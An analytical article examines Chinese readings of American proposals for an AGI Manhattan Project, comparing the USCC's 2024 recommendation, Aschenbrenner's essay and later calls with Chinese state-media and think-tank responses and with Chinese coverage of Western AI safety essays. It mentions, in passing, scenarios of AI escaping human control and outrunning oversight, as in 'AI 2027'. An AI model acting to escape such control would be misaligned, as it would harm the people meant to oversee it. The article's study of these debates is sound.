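# Chinese readings of American AGI Manhattan Project proposals as proof that safety talk masks dominance

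## The American proposals and who answers them in China

An AGI Manhattan Project is a state-funded, top-priority American program to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any other country does. The name comes from the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. American advisers, politicians and writers have proposed such a program several times since 2024, usually with China as the rival to beat. Chinese officials, state media and scholars have responded, and some have gone further, claiming that American warnings about the dangers of AI are a cover for keeping an American lead.

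The most official of the proposals came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. In the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, the commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

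Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding so that agencies could make long-term commitments to leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give a "DX" rating to goods that AI development needs. DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of others. A company must fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated ones and those of its ordinary customers, so a transformer for an AGI data center could be delivered before one that a factory had ordered months earlier.

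The commission advises Congress through hearings and an annual report, but Congress is free to ignore its recommendations. The leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its 12 members, all of whom voted for the 2024 report. The proposal therefore had bipartisan backing, but it was not a US government plan. Two of the commissioners were still explaining it to reporters in February 2025, when Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China and little intention in Congress or the Trump administration to regulate AI.

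The recommendation does not mention AI safety. It contains nothing on testing an AGI system, keeping control of it or preventing its misuse, and the only goal the commission names is American leadership. In the longer chapter behind it, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commission discusses safety mainly in a box on Chinese diplomacy, where it calls Beijing's part in the international safety talks "surface-level". The recommendation is therefore weak evidence that safety talk masks a wish for dominance, because in it the commission states the wish to lead openly and makes no safety argument.

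### Aschenbrenner's government project

Both elements appear in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published on 4 June 2024, five months before the commission reported. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time the essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The essay's forecasts were contested from the start. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny.

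Aschenbrenner's chapter *IV. The Project* sets out what the government should do about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, on the premise that no startup can handle it. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the leading Western labs will merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electric power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. He does not think this requires strict nationalization and has in mind something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project and he wants to avoid repeating that.

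Some of his reasons concern the labs themselves. He believes that Chinese intelligence could easily steal their research, including the "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, and that only the American intelligence agencies could provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection needed to stop it. He does not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command what he regards as a weapon. He argues that courts, laws and military norms have restrained the government's use of force for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test (presumably the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023). He also does not trust commercial rivals to be careful during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and greatly accelerate it, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be far too slow for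 it.

His other reasons, given in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, concern China and the balance of power. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and by his figures 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks such a lead could even allow a country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. He also thinks China could still compete, because it builds power plants much faster than the United States and could steal the algorithms it lacks. He therefore wants the labs locked down and the computing clusters built in America, and he praises US controls on exporting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as "incredibly prescient".

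He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that broke the treaty could pull decisively ahead within months. He argues that the democracies should instead build up a healthy lead, which would also buy them time for safety work. In his plan, the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal only once it is clear that it will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime. His model for dealing with allies is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb, and his models for everyone else are Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries in the second group that accepted the offer would have to give up their own superintelligence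 projects.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", a forecast of what Washington will do. The distinction is hard to maintain, because in the same chapter he calls the government project the only sane option, and in the other he writes that "the United States must win". A reader in Beijing has good grounds to take the essay as a demand, but poor grounds to take it as a description of American policy. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on track, while most of the political proposals had stalled or been reversed. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls had loosened. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 and 2028.

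### Earlier and later calls

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is older than the AGI debate. Responsible Statecraft's *Key US report on US-China ties hypes threat from Beijing*, a critical article on the commission's report for 2021, lists among the commission's habitual recommendations "Manhattan Project"-like efforts to keep the United States ahead of China in key technological and economic areas. The commission was therefore using the phrase by 2021 at the latest, about three years before Aschenbrenner's essay, and not necessarily in connection with AGI. This earlier use makes it less likely that the commission simply took its 2024 recommendation from Silicon Valley, and shows how readily it applies the same remedy to different technologies.

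In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published a call for several parallel "Manhattan-styled programs". Its *Memos to the President* proposed that one of them be a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. A steering committee would start work immediately, modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which had brought scientists into work on radar and the bomb. The memo also asked for strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data, and for a set of options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States. It described the prize as American "dominance for the next century" and included one line on international norms to reduce global risks, among the defensive measures.

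Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA officer, made a looser version of the appeal on 5 September 2025 at a Council on Foreign Relations meeting titled *A New Vision for America's National Security*. According to the prepared text, *CFR Speech* (2025), she had just visited Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. She argued that the United States won its last race of this kind by setting up the Manhattan Project, and that "we need the same level of ambition now". She did not use the term AGI, but she spoke of a technology that could become smarter than its designers. Unlike the commission, she also emphasized the Atomic Energy Commission and the rules it helped write for civilian nuclear power, and she asked who should use AI and under what rules. Two months later, the Trump administration also invoked the Manhattan Project for its Genesis Mission, a program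 to apply AI to scientific research.

These proposals differ in what they would build and in how much they say about risk. The commission does not mention safety, the think tank mentions it in one line, Slotkin raises it as a question about rules, and only Aschenbrenner treats loss of control over AI as a catastrophe that the project must prevent. The charge of bad faith depends on this difference, which a Chinese author obscures by quoting all four as one American position.

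### Whether the commission showed a Chinese race

On the day the commission reported, Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, quoted one of its members, Jacob Helberg, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts.

The evidence in the commission's technology chapter supports a weaker statement. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a long tradition of state-led technology programs, going back to Project 596, which gave China its atomic bomb in 1964. It cites the State Council's 2017 national AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. It reports an estimate that state-led investment in the chip industry had passed $150 billion since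 2014, and an official target to raise the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that 119 of almost 2,000 contracts the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020 appeared to concern AI directly.

All of this shows that the Chinese government wants to be strong in AI, but the same chapter contains much evidence that China was behind. As of October 2024, the commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had said that Chinese firms trailed their American peers by at least two years. The commission added that censorship might hold Chinese models back.

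Garrison Lovely, a journalist, attacked the gap between this material and Helberg's statement on the day of publication, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend an American program. He pointed out that the 2017 plan sets an ordinary industrial target, an AI industry worth 1 trillion renminbi by 2030, and argued that a country that expected AGI to transform its economy would hardly aim so low. He listed technical errors, including a reference to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". He also found the definition of AGI confused, since a machine as good as people and one better than the best of them at every task are different goals. As a precedent, he cited the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians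 warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four and the United States had dozens.

Lovely said he could not rule out a Chinese AGI effort. He later appended a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who relayed what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China. According to Hsu's sources, nobody at the top had ordered a crash program, and people were content to let the Americans spend the money and then catch up cheaply. This is hearsay passed on by two people, but Hsu had long promoted Chinese science, so he was unlikely to understate it.

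Lovely has the stronger case on the narrow question. The public chapter does not show a race to AGI, and Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. The commissioners had received classified briefings and may have known more than they could publish, but they asked Congress and the public to act on what they published. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of what would follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", which places the Chinese effort in the future. The best evidence for Helberg's side came two months later from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which named two institutes that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Two such institutes fall well short of a wartime program, and the think tank itself described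 the second as dedicated to safe and controllable systems.

The weakness of the case supports a Chinese critic's complaint that the Americans proposed a race without showing that anyone was racing them. But it does not establish that the commissioners knew better, because people often believe in a threat on poor evidence.

### Who speaks in China

The Chinese responses range in authority from statements by Foreign Ministry spokespeople, who speak for the government, to posts by bloggers, who speak only for themselves. Most of the interesting texts fall somewhere in between. The responses appear below from most to least authoritative.

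| Voice | Who stands behind it | What a statement there tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | The Chinese government | The official position, often in short and general terms |
| Party journals, such as *Qiushi* | The Communist Party; its Central Committee publishes *Qiushi* | What party members should study; an article by a leader outranks one by a scholar |
| *Global Times* and *China Daily* | The party newspaper *People's Daily* owns the first; the party's publicity department runs the second | An argument the party is willing to circulate, sometimes in harsher language than diplomats use |
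| State think tanks | Ministries and other state bodies | Expert opinion that may reach officials, under the author's own name |
| University scholars | Mostly public universities | A personal view, with influence that depends on the scholar |
| Commercial technology media | Private companies under state censorship | What people in the industry are reading and discussing |
| Individual commentators | The author alone | One opinion, or at most a popular mood |

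Four think tanks come up repeatedly. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has ties to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) belongs to the Foreign Ministry, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) works under the industry ministry, so its researchers tend to treat AI as a matter of factories, chips and standards. An affiliation with one of these institutes does not by itself show how close a researcher is to policy.

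The ranking is rough. A professor who advises ministers can carry more weight than a junior researcher at a state institute, and a newspaper's editorial counts for more than a guest column. The intended reader also matters. *China Daily* and the English edition of *Global Times* write largely for foreigners, so their accusations of American hypocrisy are partly attempts to persuade them, whereas a *Qiushi* essay is addressed first to Chinese officials. Because of censorship, publication proves that the authorities tolerated an argument, but not that they share it. A Chinese columnist who presents the commission's recommendation as Washington's decision makes the same mistake as an American who takes a *Global Times* column as Xi Jinping's view.

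### Four claims to keep apart

Chinese authors draw several conclusions from the American proposals, sometimes in a single paragraph, and each conclusion needs its own kind of evidence. The example sentences here are invented.

The *dominance claim* is that the United States intends to lead the world in AI and will not share first place. This claim is not about safety talk. It needs little proof in the case of the American proposals, because they state the aim themselves.

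The *insincerity claim* is that Americans who warn of AI risks, such as AI escaping human control, do not believe their own warnings and use them as cover for trying to make China stop. Because this claim is about what particular people believe, a proposal that contains no warning, such as the commission's, cannot support it.

The *conditional-caution claim* is that the warnings are sincere, but the people giving them will accept only restraints that preserve the American lead. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once victory is certain fits this description closely. A writer cannot consistently make both this claim and the insincerity claim about the same person, because the fear is real under only one of them.

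The *effect claim* is that the measures justified by the warnings preserve an American lead, whatever anyone intended. Someone making this claim might say, "Perhaps they mean well, but every chip they withhold in the name of safety keeps us a step behind." Evidence about how export controls affect Chinese AI development can confirm or refute the claim, but it would not show whether the people who issued the warnings were honest.

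## Chinese responses to the 2024 commission report

The earliest official Chinese reply to the commission's 2024 report seems to have come from Hong Kong, and it did not mention AI. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, presented the report in Washington on the morning of 19 November and said the commissioners considered ten of their 32 recommendations particularly important. The Hong Kong government responded within hours, at 4:02 a.m. on 20 November local time. In the Hong Kong SAR Government's *HKSAR Government strongly disapproves of and firmly rejects*, a spokesman complained of "groundless attacks, slanders and smears" and defended the city's security laws, elections, courts and school curriculum. The spokesman added that the United States had run a trade surplus of about $270 billion with Hong Kong over ten years and more than 1,200 American companies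 did business there.

The Hong Kong SAR Government routinely issues replies of this kind. Its *Untruthful remarks rejected* (2023) had objected to "untruthful remarks, slanders and smears" in the previous year's report, and its *US report firmly rejected* (2025) returned to the wording of 2024. The city's government had little reason to discuss an American AGI program, which had no particular bearing on Hong Kong. Its 2024 statement is official, but it does not show how anyone in China saw the AGI plan.

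### The ministries in Beijing

Reporters at China's Foreign Ministry had their first chance to ask about the report on 20 November, but none did. The ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024* (2024), contains questions about Taiwan, Thailand, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia's new nuclear doctrine and the trial of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The ministry's transcript for 22 November contains no question about the report either. A Global Times reporter asked that day about American visa restrictions on Hong Kong officials. Chinese state outlets such as Global Times often raise subjects the ministry wants to discuss, so the choice of question suggests that the AGI plan was not a high priority for the ministry.

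The lack of questions at the Commerce Ministry is more surprising, because the commission had just proposed, for the first time, that Congress end China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that spares Chinese goods much higher American tariffs. Two days later the ministry held a regular briefing, and in the English transcript reporters ask only about trade agreements in the Asia-Pacific region (MOFCOM, 2024). If no one there asked about the trade proposal, the lack of questions about AGI elsewhere is less surprising.

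The first American news stories contained no Chinese reply either. *Congressional panel urges toughing the US-China trade relationship* (Tang, 2024), an Associated Press story on the report, included no comment from the Chinese embassy in Washington. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Tong), a Reuters story on the AGI plan, quoted no Chinese official.

This evidence suggests that Beijing did not make the AGI plan a diplomatic issue that week, as one would expect if officials regarded the commission as advisory. It does not prove that the Chinese government kept silent. The Foreign Ministry briefs the press every working day, but its transcripts may be incomplete, and embassies often answer reporters by email.

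The ministry does respond to American reports on China when asked. On 23 December 2024, its spokesperson Mao Ning dismissed the annual report of another congressional body, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, as a political smear without credibility, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams US report which smears 'One Country, Two Systems'* (2024). The subject was again Hong Kong, together with Macao.

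Four days earlier, Lin Jian had made a more relevant argument in response to the Pentagon's newly published yearly assessment of Chinese military power, which estimated that China had more than 600 operational nuclear warheads. Xinhua's *China refutes US irresponsible report on military, security developments* (2024) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon amplified the "China threat" "only to justify the US desire to maintain military supremacy". In the blunter Chinese version, which Guo reports in *美发布《中国军力报告》抹黑解放军,中方批驳* for the Chinese edition of Global Times, Lin says that the Americans were merely looking for an excuse to keep their military hegemony.

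By the end of 2024, a government spokesperson had publicly argued that an American warning was a cover for American supremacy. However, the warning was about the Chinese armed forces, and Lin did not extend the argument to AI. When the ministry spoke about AI in those weeks, it asked for cooperation. At the briefing of 19 November, held before the commission's event in Washington, Lin relayed Xi Jinping's appeal to the G20 to "step up international governance and cooperation on artificial intelligence". The commission called for a race to AGI within about a day of that appeal. The contrast would have suited Chinese diplomats, but Lin did not draw it on 20 or 22 November.

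### Trade before AGI in the state press

The Chinese state press took up the report within a week and concentrated on trade. On 24 November, Global Times ran an opinion piece by Anthony Moretti, an associate professor of communication at Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania. Moretti (2024) argued that without permanent trade status, Congress would resume reviewing China's trade practices every year, as it had before 2000, and that "raw politics" could then damage trade further. He complained that bashing China was the only message anyone in Washington wanted to hear.

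Moretti was also the main commentator in China Daily's article four days later, *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024). The article mentions both new proposals near the top, the end of normal trade relations and the "Manhattan Project-like" AI program, but then deals mostly with trade. Moretti said that the trade recommendation "stands out" and that the United States looked as if it was on the defensive. The only Chinese scholar quoted, Yang Nan of the Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discussed trade and not AGI. Yang Nan said that revoking normal trade relations would break World Trade Organization rules, push up American inflation and cut the United States off from suppliers it could not easily replace.

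The article's remarks on the AGI plan all come from Moretti, an American, and are only loosely about AGI. He said that the United States had come to treat almost all Chinese technology as a threat, and that a country which does this has "nowhere to go in terms of cooperation". He also objected that products from every country collect data, so it is difficult to argue that Chinese ones are especially risky. That responds to American worries about Chinese apps and devices, but the commission had proposed that the United States build AGI, and Moretti did not discuss whether it should or what might go wrong if it did. The article is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese reaction to the plan.

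The emphasis on trade made sense because Chinese exporters had good reason to worry about tariffs and customs changes in November 2024, while the AGI plan would have cost them nothing in the short run. Xu and Yang wrote that losing normal trade relations status could bring a baseline tariff of at least 35 percent on Chinese goods, and the commission also wanted to end the duty exemption for parcels worth less than $800. These ideas had backing in Washington. Tang reported that Marco Rubio, whom Donald Trump had just chosen as secretary of state, had introduced a bill to end normal trade relations that September, and that the chairman of the House committee on China had introduced another the week before the report. Tang added that Trump had campaigned on a 60 percent tariff.

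American chip controls were just as pressing. On the day China Daily published its article, a reporter asked the Commerce Ministry about a rumor that Washington would add as many as 200 Chinese chip companies to a trade restriction list. The spokesperson, He Yadong, replied that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls (transcript, MOFCOM 2024). This charge is more careful than Lin's, because accusing a government of overstretching a concern concedes that the concern has some proper scope, while calling it an excuse denies that it is real. Both charges recur in Chinese writing on American technology policy, and the difference between them matters a good deal when the concern is AI safety.

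### The December commentary in Global Times

Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024) appeared on 30 December, almost six weeks after the AGI plan was published. It ran in the English edition under the economy heading, and its author is an unnamed expert at CCID, the institute under the industry ministry. It appears to be the only Chinese commentary of that winter to take the plan as its subject. A foreign reader might remember the headline as an accusation of bad faith, because "exposes" implies that the Americans had something to hide.

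The text is much milder than the headline. The expert attributes two aims to the plan. The first is to keep American technological dominance by speeding up AGI research, both by pooling resources and by bringing together disciplines such as computer science and neuroscience. The second is economic growth, since AGI would make production more efficient, create new services and help related industries such as cloud computing and big data. The first aim is a fair reading of the recommendation, but it was not hidden, since the commission had stated it openly. The second is the expert's own addition and seems to reflect the focus of the expert's institute on industrial upgrading.

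The expert seems to have known the plan mainly from the news. The article cites Reuters, and its description of the original Manhattan Project is almost the same as the one Tong gave in the Reuters story. Tong had also noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategies. The expert supplies some, predicting that Washington will probably set up dedicated funds for basic research, applied research, industrialization and talent training. The article omits the multiyear contracts and priority ratings for suppliers that the commission did ask for. The expert also treats the commission's advisory proposal as the position of the whole country, claiming that through it "the US has positioned AI technology as a cornerstone of national strategy", even though the same article says the plan's prospects are unclear.

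The expert comes closest to discussing safety in the opening lines, mentioning American press reports that the incoming Trump administration might repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The expert says the aim would be to speed up research in Silicon Valley and keep the American edge over China. The October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

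This remark counts against the idea that safety talk is a mask. In the expert's account, safety rules are an obstacle to American dominance, and Washington would drop them to move faster. Their quick repeal does not show that either administration was insincere, because Biden's officials wrote the rules and Trump abolished them after campaigning against them. The expert does not argue that the repeal shows insincerity, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the article.

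The expert closes by drawing three lessons for other countries from the American plan rather than condemning it. Governments should treat technological innovation as a strategic priority and plan for the long term, with steady investment and cooperation between the state and private companies. They should also concentrate resources on the biggest problems, as the original Manhattan Project did when it gathered leading scientists and engineers from the United States and abroad. On this last point, the expert writes that "the government needs to coordinate human, material, and financial resources" so that important projects can achieve breakthroughs.

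Chinese readers would recognize this advice, since the Communist Party has long claimed the ability to concentrate resources on major tasks as an advantage of its system. The commission had pointed to China's state-led technology programs before recommending one for the United States. Each side cited the other's concentrated effort as a reason for its own, and the expert even calls the American plan "a call to action for other nations".

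The article's tone is far from moral outrage, and the expert could hardly condemn a method while recommending it. The only claim it makes about American motives is the dominance claim, which it states mildly. The headline is harsher than anything in the text, but editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the word "exposes" may not be the expert's.

Garrison Lovely, an American writing in Obsolete, made a sharper criticism of the commission's plan on the day it was published. He warned that a deliberate attempt to build AGI could be profoundly destabilizing even if its makers could reliably align it with their interests, which they could not. He took the danger of AGI seriously and used it as an argument against the plan. Chinese commentators could have made the same argument without accusing anyone of insincerity, by asking why a panel so worried about security had not asked whether AGI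 would be safe, but neither the CCID expert nor China Daily did.

### How far other commentators went

To claim that safety talk masks a wish for dominance, an author has to identify an American person or institution that warns about AI, argue that they want to keep the American lead, and give some reason to think the warning is a pretext. The CCID expert does only the second. Lin Jian loosely did all three in his reply to the Pentagon, but about a different warning.

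Little Chinese commentary from the six months after the report, in Chinese or English, seems to have gone further in answering the commission. This judgment is tentative because Chinese universities and party institutes publish a great deal that never reaches the news, and a journal article or internal study from early 2025 may well have made the full argument. If so, it did not set the tone of the English-language state press, where Beijing would have put an accusation meant for foreign readers.

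The commission's AGI recommendation contains no warning about AI, so a critic who wanted to expose insincere concern had to look for it among researchers, AI companies or the officials who justified export controls.

### The "China AI threat" column of March 2025

Ding Gang, a senior editor at the *People's Daily*, came closer on 6 March 2025. In *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, published in Global Times, Ding asked why Western officials, experts and journalists had begun to warn about Chinese AI. Ding was responding to an article in The Economist on why China must not dominate AI-based warfare, and did not mention the commission or its AGI plan.

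Ding describes the warnings as mostly "a Cold War mentality", with some fear of losing technological leadership and "a splash of ideological coloring". Ding argues that Americans fear the technology less than they fear a stronger and more influential China that could challenge US hegemony. In Ding's view, Americans also reveal their own aggressive intentions by continuing to imagine how somebody might fight with AI, while Chinese companies use it for health care, supply chains and self-driving cars.

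Ding's historical evidence is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. Ding cites its restrictions on nuclear technology, satellites and precision machinery, and thinks today's controls follow the same principle that China must not have anything that could threaten Western leadership.

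The parallel describes the method well, but it does not settle the motive. CoCom's members held back technology both because they wanted to stay ahead and because they feared a heavily armed Soviet Union, and the history of CoCom does not let us separate the two motives. The contrast between peaceful Chinese AI and warlike American AI is weaker still. Ding does not address evidence such as the Chinese military's AI contracts, which the commission had already reported. Imagining an enemy's weapons also does not reveal a plan to use them, since every general staff has to imagine what an enemy might have.

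The column also only partly supports the insincerity claim. Ding mocks the warnings as theater, with a script and a theme song, which sounds like an accusation of pretense. But Ding attributes them to anxiety, even hysteria. On that account, the Americans really are frightened but are mistaken about what frightens them. Ding also predicts that the embargoes will fail and end up as museum exhibits next to CoCom's archives, because open-source software and Chinese engineers will get around them. If that is right, the embargoes may express a wish for dominance but will not preserve it for long, which counts against the effect claim.

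The column differs most clearly from an attack on AI safety in the danger it discusses. Ding answers people who fear AI in Chinese hands, while AI safety researchers fear that people will lose control of AI, wherever it is built. A Chinese official can reject talk of a Chinese threat by saying that China's intentions are peaceful, but that reply doesn't address a warning about machines that nobody intends to be dangerous. Ding regards technology as "fundamentally a tool" and war as a matter of national strategy. This view leaves no room for an AI system that acts against its owners, so Ding never considers whether Americans sincerely fear such a system.

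### The reply to the 2025 report

The commission published its next annual report on 18 November 2025, this time emphasizing quantum computing in its technology proposals. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commissioners urged Congress to start a broad initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI. They wrote that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy. A critic could have quoted that sentence alone as evidence that the United States seeks dominance.

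The official replies were again about Hong Kong. The city's government and the Foreign Ministry's office there both protested. Chen and Ma, in *Beijing slams US report ‘smearing’ Hong Kong business environment, achievements*, quote the office's spokesman as urging American politicians to "stop fabricating so-called annual reports".

Global Times responded on 19 November with *USCC’s Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025), a broader attack that never mentions AI. In it, Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, calls the report "a highly politicized document based on pre-set conclusions". The article adds that the report's real purpose is to create a favorable climate of opinion so that the United States can find shortcuts in its competition with China. This accusation of bad faith goes further than anything the CCID expert had written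 about the commission a year earlier. The accusation concerns the commission's picture of China, especially its complaint that subsidized Chinese factories flood world markets and that Beijing uses its hold on supply chains as a weapon.

The paper replies that Washington is the one using supply chains as weapons. It lists the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, the entity list (foreign companies to which American firms may not export without a license), the application of American law abroad, and pressure on the Netherlands and South Korea to join in. It argues that the United States has used these measures to turn technological leadership into "a tool of containment". It describes China's controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts, as countermeasures that regulate exports without banning them. That description is generous, because export licensing gives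 Beijing leverage over foreign buyers, much as the chip controls do for Washington.

Of these responses, the Global Times passage on containment comes closest to claiming that American safety measures have the effect of holding China back. A critic could make that claim about the chip controls if Americans had justified them as a precaution against dangerous AI. But Global Times does not link the controls to AI safety, and the American government had defended them mainly as a way to deny advanced computing to the Chinese military.

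The paper was more careful than the CCID expert to distinguish the commission's position from that of the United States as a whole. It noted that the Trump administration had recently shown some flexibility toward China, especially after a meeting between the two countries' leaders, and blamed the report on hostile forces in Congress that wanted to reverse the improvement.

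## How Silicon Valley's essays were read in China

The essays that American AI researchers and executives have published since 2024 give a suspicious Chinese reader much more material than the commission's recommendation did for arguing that safety talk masks a pursuit of dominance. Several of them both warn of catastrophe and argue that China must not get ahead. But many Chinese readers encountered these essays in summaries and translations that left out the references to China.

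Calvin Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four such essays. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the research on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the online magazine AI Frontiers published it on 18 May 2026. One of the four essays is Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which describes a government project to beat China to superintelligence. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses how states might deter one another from building such systems. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts an American-Chinese race to superintelligence. The most recent essay, "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the dangers of powerful AI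 and possible defenses.

| Essay | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Sources that mention US-China competition | State-affiliated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately | None found |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately | A state-backed think tank |
| "AI 2027" | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% | The Paper, a state-owned news site |
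| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% | The Paper |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Commercial outlets produced nearly all the coverage. The most careful pieces came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging platform WeChat with millions of followers each, and the busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Duff suggests that the larger numbers for the later essays reflect growing Chinese interest in advanced AI, especially after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. But "Superintelligence Strategy" came out after DeepSeek's success and still attracted the fewest articles.

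Of the four essays, only "Situational Awareness" calls for an AGI Manhattan Project, so its figures matter most here. The 13 articles about it include a second wave from about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported high returns. As a result, some Chinese readers first heard of him as a successful investor.

About 52 of the 61 sources (85 percent) took no position on the essay they described. Duff calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement". AI Era, for instance, summarized Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and described him as "gentle and elegant", although he is among the most prominent American supporters of chip export controls against China. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car discussing dinner while the front has already gone over a cliff.

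The 85 percent figure is good evidence that Chinese technology media did not treat the essays as American propaganda, but weaker evidence of sympathy. Journalists may relay a text without comment because they respect it, but also because they are cautious or short of time.

Duff collected only what anyone could find online, so the search would miss internal reports circulated by Chinese ministries and think tanks, as well as anything that censors or authors had already deleted. Officials who read English could also use the originals, which all appear to have been freely accessible in mainland China. Duff concludes that there was "no coherent, state-led narrative" about transformative AI in China. The evidence supports this for published writing up to the spring of 2026, but it cannot show what officials thought of Aschenbrenner in private.

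### The missing passages about China

Only 43 percent of the sources, about 26 of them, mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing, although it is central to all four essays. If each source covered one essay, the percentages imply that about half of the 19 pieces on Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and on "Superintelligence Strategy" mentioned it.

The gap between 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay probably reflects their different structures. In "AI 2027" the race drives the plot, and an American company called OpenBrain keeps going partly because a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. Without the race, it is hard to explain in a summary why the characters act as they do. Amodei's essay is a survey of dangers, so an editor can cut a few paragraphs without affecting the rest. Amodei also names the Chinese Communist Party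 itself as a threat, which makes those paragraphs riskier to print.

Some of the changes were slight. One technology outlet replaced Amodei's reference to the Chinese government with one to people who might misuse AI to seize power. A headhunting firm that translated his essay replaced the Chinese Communist Party's name with "large state entities". AI Era went further with "AI 2027" and printed a timeline that omitted every Chinese event. In that version, the world's most expensive AI system appears in late 2025, AI begins to automate AI research, and by December 2027 humans have only months left to control their own future. The danger is clear, but the timeline leaves out that fear of China makes the Americans in the story unwilling to stop.

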